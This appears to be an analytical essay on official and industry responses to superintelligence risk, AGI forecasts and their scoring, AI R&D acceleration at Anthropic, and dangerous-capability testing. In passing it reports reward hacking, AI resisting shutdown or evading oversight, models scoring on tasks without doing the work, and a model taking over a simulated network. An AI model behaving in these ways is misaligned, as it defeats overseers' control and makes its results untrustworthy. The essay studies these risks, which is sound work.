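The nonprofits discussed superintelligence in more depth than any company in the table. Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute proposed research on four problems, including scalable oversight and reward hacking. It described reward hacking as a system taking its objective very literally, for example by causing problems so that it can earn a reward for solving them, and cited academic work on the subject from 2011. X discussed some of the same failures in the same month, but the institute also explained why they would matter more as systems became more capable and harder to stop.

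MIRI also reproduces a response from its researcher Andrew Critch, who wrote that in his own field, machine learning, it is often quicker to build something and see what happens than to work out the result in advance. He thought nobody should develop a superintelligent machine that way. He pointed to computer security as the example to follow, because companies there spend much of their research effort trying to break into their own systems.

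The Future of Life Institute also warned that people could lose control gradually, because those who didn't hand decisions to efficient systems would be at a disadvantage. It added that safety research could be underfunded unless someone funded it for the public good, because profitable research attracts more investment. Huw Price of Cambridge recalled that Good had valued an ultraintelligent machine at a million times the economic worth of John Maynard Keynes, but added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning the value might be negative.

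Members of the public also raised the subject. One feared a machine that understood how easily people could turn it off and did not want them to. Good and Bostrom had made a similar argument about off switches, and none of the trade associations in the table mentioned it.

The professional societies were sceptical of superintelligence but accepted that AI could pose other dangers. In its response to OSTP, the AAAI wrote that most AI researchers doubted Bostrom's account and that false fears should not curtail research. The Association for Computing Machinery's group on AI thought broadly intelligent, superhuman systems were decades away and might never come. It warned that exaggerated optimism was also harmful, because people might rely on AI where it was not good enough.

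Although the AAAI considered superintelligence a distraction, it called safety research urgent and wanted a new discipline of AI safety engineering. It also asked the government to consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings so that people could keep up. Few respondents on either side proposed such a specific constraint.

This comparison does not support Hagemann's claim very well. In July 2016 the more detailed accounts of superintelligence came from Oxford, MIRI and the Future of Life Institute, while the best work from industry dealt with accidents in ordinary systems. MIRI's selection makes everyone it quoted look better, including companies. Industry looks less attentive in the full responses from trade associations, which MIRI mostly left out.

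### The White House report

OSTP held four workshops alongside the consultation. *The White House Considers the Future of AI* (Conn, 2016), written for the Future of Life Institute about the first two, says the speakers mostly wanted to concentrate on jobs, privacy and bias. Oren Etzioni, who ran the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, opened the series by arguing that there was ample time to deal with AGI later. When an audience member questioned him, he added that complex software would increasingly behave in unexpected ways.

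On 12 October 2016, the White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a report by a committee of the National Science and Technology Council. The committee described an intelligence explosion much like Good's and warned that if the resulting machines controlled enough critical systems, humans might be "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst". This is a level 2 account, and it covers superintelligence more fully than any company response in the table.

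The committee called this scenario a dystopian vision and did not endorse it. It noted that the scenario had long appeared in science fiction and that some influential industry leaders had recently drawn attention to it. It contrasted the scenario with the more positive view of many researchers, who expected AI to serve as an assistant, trainer or teammate. The committee concluded that long-term concerns about super-intelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy".

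Part of the reason was that the committee expected general AI to be "at least decades" away. It based this estimate on "the current consensus of the private-sector expert community", with which it agreed. It also saw a "broad chasm" between existing systems and general AI, and judged that decades of attempts to cross it had made little progress.

On this point the government was following the private sector, so if the estimate was wrong, officials and the experts they relied on were both wrong. The committee also made the agreement sound firmer than its evidence suggested. It cited a survey in which half the AI researchers who responded thought human-level AI was at least 50 percent likely by 2040. That was only 24 years away, and anyone who gave even odds by then must have thought it could arrive sooner.

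The committee suggested ways to watch for change, such as repeated surveys and prediction markets. It also asked researchers what would show that general AI was approaching. Some named success at broader, less structured tasks, such as a robot doing all the routine cleaning of a house as well as a person. Others expected a single method to replace the separate techniques then in use. The most common technical answer was transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learned in one area to new ones.

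These signs could have served as triggers for a plan. The committee asked a government subcommittee to monitor them and asked companies to tell the government when they were likely to reach one of them. But it did not say what anyone should do after a warning, so the report does not reach level 4. The request to companies also shows that officials expected them to notice the approach of general AI first.

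Most of the White House report dealt with nearer-term problems. Engadget's *The White House reveals proposals to research and fund AI* (2016) highlighted proposals to train federal employees, study automation's effect on jobs and adapt existing regulations instead of writing broad new ones. The government had spent $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015 and expected to spend $1.2 billion in 2016. Engadget also noted that Google, Facebook, Microsoft, IBM and Amazon had just formed their own body, the Partnership on AI, to support research and recommend ethical practices.

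### Are the right policies the same either way?

The committee had a further argument, which did not depend on knowing when AGI would come:

1. Fears about superintelligence may or may not be justified.
2. If they are justified, the government should deal with existing security, privacy and safety risks and invest in research on longer-term ones.
3. If they are not justified, it should do almost exactly the same.
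4. The fears should therefore make little difference to policy for now.

The conclusion follows if the second and third steps are true, and in 2016 there was a fair case for both. Many of those most worried about superintelligence, including OpenAI, Bostrom's institute and the Future of Life Institute, wanted more research on technical problems. Soares advised against broad regulation because experts were so uncertain about the future of AI. MIRI called the White House report "very promising" and its recommendations on AGI reasonable.

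Work on near-term problems could also help with later ones. Kay Firth-Butterfield, who led the ethics advisory panel of the AI company Lucid, told Conn that learning how to explain today's automated decisions would make future systems easier to understand. Another workshop speaker's team had worked on traffic lights that anticipate traffic and had at first forgotten about pedestrians. Engineers can learn from this small example of a system optimising the wrong thing even if they don't believe in superintelligence.

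But the argument fails for any precaution that is useful only against superintelligence. Such a precaution is worth its cost *c* when *p* × *H* is greater than *c*, where *H* is the loss it could prevent and *p* is the chance that it will prevent that loss. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agency costs $1 billion over 20 years and has a 1 percent chance of preventing a loss of $1 trillion. The expected benefit is $10 billion, so the agency is worth funding. If the fears are baseless, *p* is zero and the money is wasted. The right policy therefore depends on whether the fears are baseless, unless every precaution worth taking against superintelligence has other benefits that justify its cost.

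The committee's own advice includes such an exception, research on how to manage superintelligence. This research is much less valuable if superintelligence is impossible, and the right amount to spend on it depends on how likely the danger is. Policies that are "almost exactly the same" could therefore have very different budgets.

The argument also assumes that the government will have time to change course. If an inspectorate takes eight years to set up and clear signs of danger appear five years ahead, the government would have to start three years before it saw them. Waiting for evidence is a bad plan if the transition is as sudden as Good feared.

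President Obama relied on having that time. In the *Wired* interview published the same month, which MIRI quotes, he said there was "some prudence in thinking about benchmarks" that would show general intelligence on the horizon. He spoke of three or five decades and expected "our kids, or our grandkids" to see it coming and figure it out. He said that he and others had spoken to people such as Musk who were concerned about superintelligence, but he disagreed with them about how urgent the problem was.

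Some people who feared superintelligence did want different policies. Altman had written in 2015 that governments should regulate the development of superhuman machine intelligence, and Musk had favoured some regulatory oversight. Soares wanted policymakers, in the long term, to encourage AI developers to cooperate across companies and countries rather than race. A government that saw AI mainly as a source of military advantage would have good reason to race.

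### What the Pentagon's advisers concluded

*Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) started from an interest in military advantage. The Pentagon's research office commissioned the study from JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government. Officials at the office were interested in building more general AI. They wrote in the statement of work that robust machines for uncertain environments would require a science of AGI, and asked whether the necessary breakthroughs had occurred.

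JASON answered that generally they had not. Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, had produced remarkable results, but it advanced one domain at a time. The scientists saw "no present signs" of a matching revolution in AGI and advised the Pentagon to keep its spending on AGI modest. They took their definition of AGI from Wikipedia, which suggests they had little official work to build on.

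They wrote that the claimed existential threats from AI "seem at best uninformed" to most computer scientists. They mainly argued that the predictions came from AGI, a small research area, while the rapid progress was happening in other areas and might affect AGI "only modestly". They also quoted a panel of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, the Stanford project that Horvitz had started. The panel had found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind.

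This reasoning has a weakness that readers could have spotted at the time. JASON itself warned that the boundary between existing AI and AGI kept moving, and noted that people had long thought Go required something like general intelligence. It also explained that engineers could adapt a network trained on one set of images to another set by retraining only the top few layers. This is a limited form of transfer learning, the sign of approaching general AI that researchers had most often named to the White House.

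The scientists were more alert to ordinary failures. The Pentagon had asked about the open letter that Musk and others signed in 2015, and whether anyone could verify that AI systems would do what people wanted. JASON replied that the methods for verifying this were immature. It explained that deep neural networks fail in ways that people have little intuition for, so testers would have to go beyond the expected conditions and look for surprises. JASON recognised a real problem of control but dismissed the catastrophe that others feared might follow from it.

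Its list of briefers shows where this view came from. Seventeen people spoke to the group in June and July 2016: nine from universities, seven from government and one, Peter Norvig of Google, from a company. None represented OpenAI, DeepMind or Bostrom's institute. The speakers included Tom Dietterich, president of the AAAI, and at least one prominent critic, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who had been warning about superintelligence for several years. Russell gave a talk on the prospects for general intelligence, but the group still sided with the majority of the profession.

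JASON also found that only large organisations with huge datasets and many processors could do some of the most advanced AI research. The Pentagon therefore had an early warning that it might lose track of that research. The JASON advisers recommended expert programme officers and shared computing resources for researchers, but not regular access to the companies' own work.

### From Musk's warning to Altman's

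Musk made the opposite case to the National Governors Association in Rhode Island in July 2017. He said that he had access to the most advanced AI, that people should be really concerned about it and that it was a fundamental risk to human civilisation. He argued that regulation usually follows accidents, and that with AI this would be too late. If that is true, the 2016 committee's argument fails, but Musk gave the governors little evidence for it.

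Doug Ducey, the Republican governor of Arizona, said he was surprised that Musk wanted rules before anyone knew exactly what they were dealing with. Musk replied that the government should start by learning more. Just over a week later Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook called talk of doomsday scenarios "pretty irresponsible", so a governor who looked to leading technology entrepreneurs for advice would have found them divided.

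The companies building AGI were open about their aims. In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI said it was worried that the final stage of AGI development could become a race without time for adequate safety precautions. It promised that if another careful project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it instead.

In its National AI Strategy of September 2021, the British government said that it took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning AGI whose goals differ from those of people. It also assigned its Office for AI to coordinate work across government to assess long-term risks. The statement about AGI was unusually direct for a government, but it is a level 1 mention because it doesn't explain how the harm would come about. It came almost six years after OpenAI's founding announcement and nearly five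 years after the White House's more detailed account.

Three months later Ozzie Gooen, who ran a nonprofit research group on forecasting, asked in an online post why governments didn't seem to mind that companies were explicitly trying to make AGIs. His post was not a survey of official opinion. The British sentence shows that at least one government had some concern, and others may have had concerns they kept private. The documents of 2016 and 2017 suggest why the United States didn't seem to mind. Officials had heard the warning, but most experts told them that AGI was far off, and much of the industry asked them not to regulate. They had no sign of danger that would justify overruling either group.

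The releases of ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023 made AI's abilities visible to people who had never read a technical paper. That same March, the British government published a white paper that proposed no new AI regulator, though it listed existential risk from AGI among the unlikely but severe risks that officials should monitor.

On 16 May Altman testified to a US Senate subcommittee. Senator Richard Blumenthal reminded him of his 2015 warning about superhuman machine intelligence, then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. Altman responded about jobs. He talked about the technology causing significant harm to the world only after another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, pointed out that Altman had not described his worst fear.

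The senator had found the warning but read it as a more familiar problem, and Altman did not correct him at first. Altman was more specific about remedies. Besides his licensing agency, he proposed safety standards with tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model could copy itself and escape onto other computers. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who testified beside him, opposed a new agency and wanted rules for particular uses of AI, much as the trade groups had in 2016.

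Two weeks later the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who led competing frontier developers, all signed it. So did Horvitz, who had helped to lead the sceptical AAAI panel of 2009 and was by then Microsoft's chief scientific officer. But the statement is only level 1 because it proposed no mechanism, and hundreds of academics and Ted Lieu, a member of Congress, also signed it.

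### The Bletchley Declaration

Governments reacted within months. Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei on 24 May, and the statement after the meeting listed existential threats among the risks discussed. In September Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted the extinction statement in her annual address to the European Parliament.

In late October the British government published a discussion paper on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. It explained that people might lose control of AI by handing over too many decisions, or because a system actively worked to gain influence and avoid oversight, and it reported that experts disagreed about how likely this was. With this paper Britain reached level 2 in its own name, seven years after the White House. Sunak argued in a speech that only the organisations developing AI were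 testing its safety, and that governments should not let them mark their own homework. He announced the institute now called UK AISI to do some of that testing for the state.

On 1 November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed the Bletchley Declaration. They recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or unintentional. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they named "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" as a source of substantial risk. They also accepted that the models' capabilities were hard to predict because people did not fully understand them.

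The negotiators left out AGI, superintelligence and extinction, all of which the White House committee had written about in 2016. The committee had described the danger in more alarming terms than the 28 governments did, but had firmly concluded that it should not affect policy. The governments agreed to cooperate on identifying the risks and to meet again. They said frontier developers had a "particularly strong responsibility" for making their systems safe, but the declaration did not bind any company to do so.

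## Forecasts of when AGI would arrive

The governments at Bletchley agreed that AI could cause catastrophic harm, but they gave no dates. By then, people at AI companies had been giving dates for more than ten years. A date isn't much use unless the forecaster also says what will arrive and how likely it is. Most of the best-known forecasts leave out at least one of these.

### Dates from companies

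Shane Legg made one of the earliest company forecasts, and one of the few with probabilities. In a 2011 interview on LessWrong, he gave human-level AI a 10 percent chance by 2018, 50 percent by 2028 and 90 percent by 2050, assuming no global catastrophe. That December he wrote on his blog that within eight years he expected an "impressive proto-AGI", meaning a system that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language. In 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he still gave AGI a 50 percent chance by 2028, defining AGI as a machine that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks people typically can.

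In 2016 the White House, following private-sector experts, said general AI was "at least decades" away. Legg was then giving even odds of AGI by 2028, only 12 years later. Officials who wanted the view of the people trying to build AGI would have had to ask them specifically, rather than private-sector experts in general.

Elon Musk made a vaguer and more alarming forecast in November 2014, in a comment on the website Edge that soon disappeared. He put "the risk of something seriously dangerous happening" within five years, or ten at most, but did not say what the dangerous thing would be or how likely it was. He added that people without direct exposure to groups like DeepMind had no idea how fast AI was moving. Schmidt made the same argument in 2023.

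Later company documents define the AI they are forecasting more clearly but don't give probabilities. In "Governance of superintelligence" (May 2023), OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever called it "conceivable" that within ten years AI would exceed experts in most domains and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations. Google DeepMind researchers wrote in an April 2025 paper on AGI safety that they found it "plausible" that powerful AI would arrive by 2030, by which they meant a system that matches the top 1 percent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Either word could describe a 10 percent chance or a 60 percent chance. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis was more precise in January 2026, when he gave AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving by the end of the decade.

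Dario Amodei of Anthropic has given the most dates, for targets that have become more demanding:

- In August 2023 he said that a model which seemed like a generally well-educated person after an hour's conversation could be two or three years away.
- In October 2024 he wrote that "powerful AI" could come as early as 2026, though it could also take much longer. He defined it as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and able to work alone on tasks that take days or weeks.
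- In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House that it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027.
- In February 2026 he put the chance at 90 percent within ten years, and had a hunch, at roughly even odds, that it would take only one to three.

The change from "could" in 2024 to "expect" in 2025 turned a possibility into a forecast, which will very soon prove right or wrong.

OpenAI has also set goals. In October 2025 Altman said the company aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, and added that it might "totally fail". On 6 September 2026 OpenAI said that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first goal. By "intern" it meant a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful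 four-to-eight-hour tasks had still needed human intervention. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes OpenAI as saying it is "making strong progress" towards the second goal. These goals are weaker evidence of foresight than a forecast about the world, because OpenAI chose the targets, funded the work and judged the result.

### Dates from public bodies

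In a February 2024 report on large language models, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee thought it "almost certain" that existential risks would not materialise within three years and "highly likely" that they would not within a decade. British intelligence analysts use those phrases for probabilities of at least 95 percent and of 80 to 90 percent. If the committee meant them in that sense, it put the chance of such risks materialising at up to 5 percent by February 2027 and 10 to 20 percent by 2034. Those are high odds for a catastrophe, yet the committee treated its judgement as a reason to concentrate on more immediate risks. It was also forecasting harm rather than the arrival of AGI, which could happen without causing any.

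The boldest official forecast came from Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission. At the EU's 2025 budget conference, she recalled that officials had once expected AI to approach human reasoning only around 2050. "Now we expect this to happen already next year," she said (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025, *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*). Her date was as early as Amodei's earliest for powerful AI, but her target was less precisely defined and she gave no probability. When the Irish Council for Civil Liberties asked for the evidence behind her forecast, the Commission pointed to published statements by AI executives, including Amodei and Altman, so the forecast was not independent of the companies' own.

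Negele and colleagues estimate that AI will match or exceed people at most economically useful cognitive work between 2030 and 2040, or possibly earlier. They reviewed about 300 publications, compared existing forecasts, and checked whether shortages of computing power, data or better algorithms would rule out an early date. They work mainly at RAND and at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. The two institutes published the study in December 2025 and reposted it in May 2026. The title page names no government client, though readers could take the forecast for an official estimate because of RAND's long history of government work. The study's main recommendation is for the European Commission's president to request a report on preparing for AGI, which suggests that she had not yet done so.

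The International AI Safety Report is closer to an official view, because about 30 governments nominate experts to advise on it. The February 2026 edition says that by 2030 AI progress might plausibly slow down, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. This falls short of a level 3 forecast because nothing that happens before 2030 could prove it wrong, but it is sensible advice for planners, who need to prepare for all three possibilities.

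Governments may expect AGI sooner than they say publicly. Ben Buchanan, President Biden's adviser on AI until January 2025, told the journalist Ezra Klein in March 2025 that extraordinarily capable systems would quite likely arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. If his White House colleagues shared this view, some American officials' forecasts were about as early as Legg's.

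### Dates from researchers and forecasters

People who don't speak for a company or government tend to give later dates, though the dates depend heavily on the question. In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the group asked about fully automating every occupation instead, the forecast didn't reach 50% until 2116. Since occupations are made up of tasks, the two dates should be close, so most of the 69-year gap probably comes from the wording.

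The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to predict better, surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026. It used a strict definition of AGI, requiring AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median panellist gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming AGI did arrive by then, the experts' median forecast for its arrival was 2050. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records on other forecasting questions, gave 2047.

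Forecasters on the public site Metaculus gave much earlier dates. In late July 2026 their combined estimate was August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI that passes a short list of tests, and October 2032 for a "general" one that must also do things like assemble a model car. The second date is close to those of Legg and Hassabis, so by 2026 some outsiders had come to expect AGI about as soon as the companies did.

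### How to score a forecast

The usual way to grade a probability is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts:

**Brier score = (probability − outcome)²**

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving by a certain date and another gives it 5 percent.

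| Forecast | Score if AGI arrives by the date | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 5% | 0.9025 | 0.0025 |

The first forecaster gets a mediocre score either way, while the second scores almost perfectly if AGI does not arrive and terribly if it does. Which of them should expect to do better depends on the true chance, *q*. Their expected scores are equal when *q* is 27.5 percent, halfway between their forecasts. A forecaster who states a probability *p* will on average score (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The first term is smallest when *p* equals *q*, and the second is due to luck, which no forecaster can remove. Forecasters therefore have an incentive to state the probability they believe.

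Almost nobody can yet apply this formula to AGI forecasts, because most of the deadlines lie ahead and words like "conceivable" can't be entered into it. A machine might also meet Legg's definition but not the Forecasting Research Institute's, and people would then disagree about whether to score the outcome as 1 or 0. The results so far are also biased against early forecasts. On most definitions AGI has not arrived, so every predicted date that has passed was wrong, while later predictions, such as 2090, can't be checked yet.

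Forecasts of narrower events with deadlines are the best substitute. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked whether an AI would perform at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters gave this a 2.3 percent chance on average, and AI experts 8.6 percent. An AI did so in July 2025, so the average forecasts score 0.95 and 0.84, both close to the worst possible score of 1. One question proves little about anyone's judgement, but the institute has also concluded from more recent benchmark results that the median expert on its 2026 panel is substantially underestimating progress. The panel's forecast of 2050 may well be too late for the same reason.

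### Company forecasts that have come due

Company leaders have mostly erred in the opposite direction.

| Forecast | Due | Stated chance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg, 2011: human-level AI | 2018 | 10% | Did not happen (Brier score 0.01) |
| Legg, 2011: a proto-AGI | End of 2019 | None | No system had learned everything he listed |
| Musk, 2014: "something seriously dangerous" | November 2024 | None | Nothing that clearly fits |
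| Musk, July 2020: AI vastly smarter than humans | July 2025 | None | Did not happen |
| Musk, March 2024: AI smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | "Probably" | Did not happen |
| Mark Zuckerberg, January 2025: AI that can work as a mid-level engineer | End of 2025 | "Probably" | Doubtful |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI writes 90 percent of code | September 2025 | None | Not across the industry |
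| OpenAI, October 2025: a research intern | September 2026 | None | Met, by OpenAI's own measurements |

Musk's record is the worst. If "probably" in 2024 meant 60 percent, he scored 0.36 on that forecast, where lower is better, and someone who had said 5 percent would have scored 0.0025. He had run his own AI company, xAI, since 2023, which by his 2014 reasoning put him in an excellent position to know. In January 2026 he moved the date again, to the end of 2026 or 2027 at the latest.

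Zuckerberg also had inside information and one of the largest AI budgets in the world. In July 2026 he said that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, had advanced more slowly than he had expected. Altman had made a similar prediction in January 2025, when he wrote that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. Amodei said in October 2025 that his forecast about code had come true inside Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. That may be right, but his original forecast had seemed to be about code in general.

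Executives who are raising money have a reason to forecast that AGI will arrive soon, but honest people inside a company could also forecast dates that are too early. They see what a new model can do at its best months before the public does, yet they have no such advantage in judging how long other firms will take to use it or how often it will fail at routine work.

Legg's forecast has held up better than most. He has kept to 2028 since 2011, and he gave only a 10 percent chance to an earlier date that has since passed without AGI. Some of this may be luck, since his interviewer asked many other AI researchers the same questions and people now remember the answers that look good.

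### How fast AI has been improving

Measurements of AI progress can test part of a forecast before its deadline. Someone who expects AGI in 2028 should expect rapid improvement now, and a long plateau would be evidence against that forecast.

The best-known measure is the time horizon, devised by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that models soon master any one benchmark, and scores on its replacement aren't comparable. METR therefore combined three sets of mostly software tasks and rated each task by how long a human expert needs for it, from a second to a full working day. For each model, METR fits a curve of success rate against task length. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

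From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months. Several estimates made in 2026 put the recent doubling time at around four months or less. But succeeding half the time isn't good enough for most jobs, and horizons are much shorter when METR requires a higher success rate. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50 percent success rate but only 27 minutes at 80 percent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

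The gap has not closed since. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's time horizons for the best public models in early 2026 as about 12 hours at 50 percent success, with a range of 5 to 61 hours, and about an hour and a half at 80 percent. METR thought the companies' unreleased models probably reached 16 hours or more at 50 percent and 3 to 4 hours at 80 percent. It also found that in at least 16 percent of the runs counted as successes on tasks longer than eight hours, the model had got its score without properly doing the work.

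These choices move a forecast by years. With a horizon of 12 hours in March 2026 that doubles every four months, public models would reach a month of full-time work (about 167 hours) in mid-2027. With a horizon of an hour and a half that doubles every seven months, they would reach it in early 2030. Neither date is a forecast of AGI. Second Thoughts argued in 2025 that METR's study provided little evidence about AGI, except against the most aggressive forecasts, because even a very long horizon on tidy software tasks doesn't show that a model can replace most workers. That is still true, but the trend has since become steeper, which weakens the evidence against early dates.

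The measure is also nearing its upper limit. METR considers readings above 16 hours unreliable with its existing tasks, and making harder ones means paying experts to spend days on each. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes the abilities that matter for AI research as "getting harder to measure" even as they improve.

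A second measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines scores from many benchmarks into a single scale, so it doesn't depend on one set of tasks and can be used to compare models from 2023 and 2026. Epoch AI, the research institute that produces the index, found that the best score grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. Its paper *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of progress and tested which curve best predicted data that hadn't been used to fit it. The paper found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem in steps before answering. If that explanation is right, the acceleration could be a one-time increase in the rate of progress. No score on the index corresponds to AGI, so the index can't be used to predict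 when AGI will arrive either.

### The pace at Anthropic

Forecasters disagree most about what happens when AI starts to speed up AI research, as Good supposed it would. METR staff studied this at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, using data on unreleased models and about 15 staff interviews. METR published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff took no payment, but Anthropic had the right to remove anything non-public, and METR writes that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative".

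METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the main measurement, which is that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index grew 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

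The number depends on the method. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR suggested that the lower figure may have arisen because Anthropic's older scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds METR's cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow.

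METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training had not caused the current acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of it. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated that the newest internal model made them around 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people had answered with little thought and a company doesn't speed up as much as its individual workers do.

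Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a figure near 12 is not absurd. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Her reasoning runs as follows:

1. Models improve through better algorithms and through more computing power. If each supplied half of the earlier progress and only algorithms speed up, they must improve three times as fast to double the total, since ½ × 3 + ½ × 1 = 2. Allowing for uncertainty, she uses two to three times.
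2. Better algorithms need both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, and the rate of discovery is proportional to √(labour × computing power), then tripling it with the same computing power takes nine times the labour. Doubling it takes four times.
3. The easy discoveries go first, so keeping up the faster pace takes still more labour. She settles on roughly ten times.

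She writes that if AI keeps multiplying labour in this way, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. The forecast depends mostly on the second step. If experiments matter more than labour, the doubling would have required an even larger boost to researchers, but they would also reach the limits of their computing power sooner. METR saw no bottleneck likely to stop progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times and it was not confident. Her date is best read as a conditional forecast that will be easy to check.

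Anthropic had already published lower estimates of the speed-up. According to thezvi, the document it released with its model Opus 5.5 in September gave an estimate of at least 1.5 times. The equivalent document for a later model, Haiku 5.5, gave 1.7. METR's figure of 1.9 is higher because it included models that Anthropic had not released. Anthropic also said on 17 September that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development work, up from under 1 percent in February. That figure measures who directs the work rather than its pace. AI can speed up work without leading it, and staff told METR that most of the speed-up came from AI assisting people.

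Anthropic's private estimates were higher than its public ones. In the public version of its August risk report, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and judged that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration" (quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). How close the figure is to two matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling as a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the company's July models had already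 crossed that threshold, although most of the researchers involved leaned against this.

Some well-informed outsiders had expected a much smaller speed-up. In the spring, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was too early to tell whether an acceleration had begun. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to thezvi. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He defended the redactions, saying that explaining the speed-up would help others go faster. The company did know more than outsiders on this question, and thezvi backed a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic to find out what it knows.

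But Anthropic anticipated the change less clearly than this suggests. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares successive versions of the prospectus for Anthropic's planned public share sale, which had to disclose risks to investors. In October Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. Eight days later it announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. It did not say which models, how much faster they would make its research, or by when.

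## Testing models for dangerous abilities

It may take years to check a forecast, but anyone with access to a model can test now whether it is dangerous. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) distinguish between dangerous-capability evaluations, which test what harm a model could do, and alignment evaluations, which test whether it is inclined to do it. They suggest treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues the wrong goals. Their examples of extreme harm include tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

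### How a test works

The tester chooses a harm, builds a task that represents it, runs the model on the task several times and compares the results with a threshold. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release to the public. The harm was an AI system taking over a company's computer network without human help. To test for it, AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a person about 20 hours.

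According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

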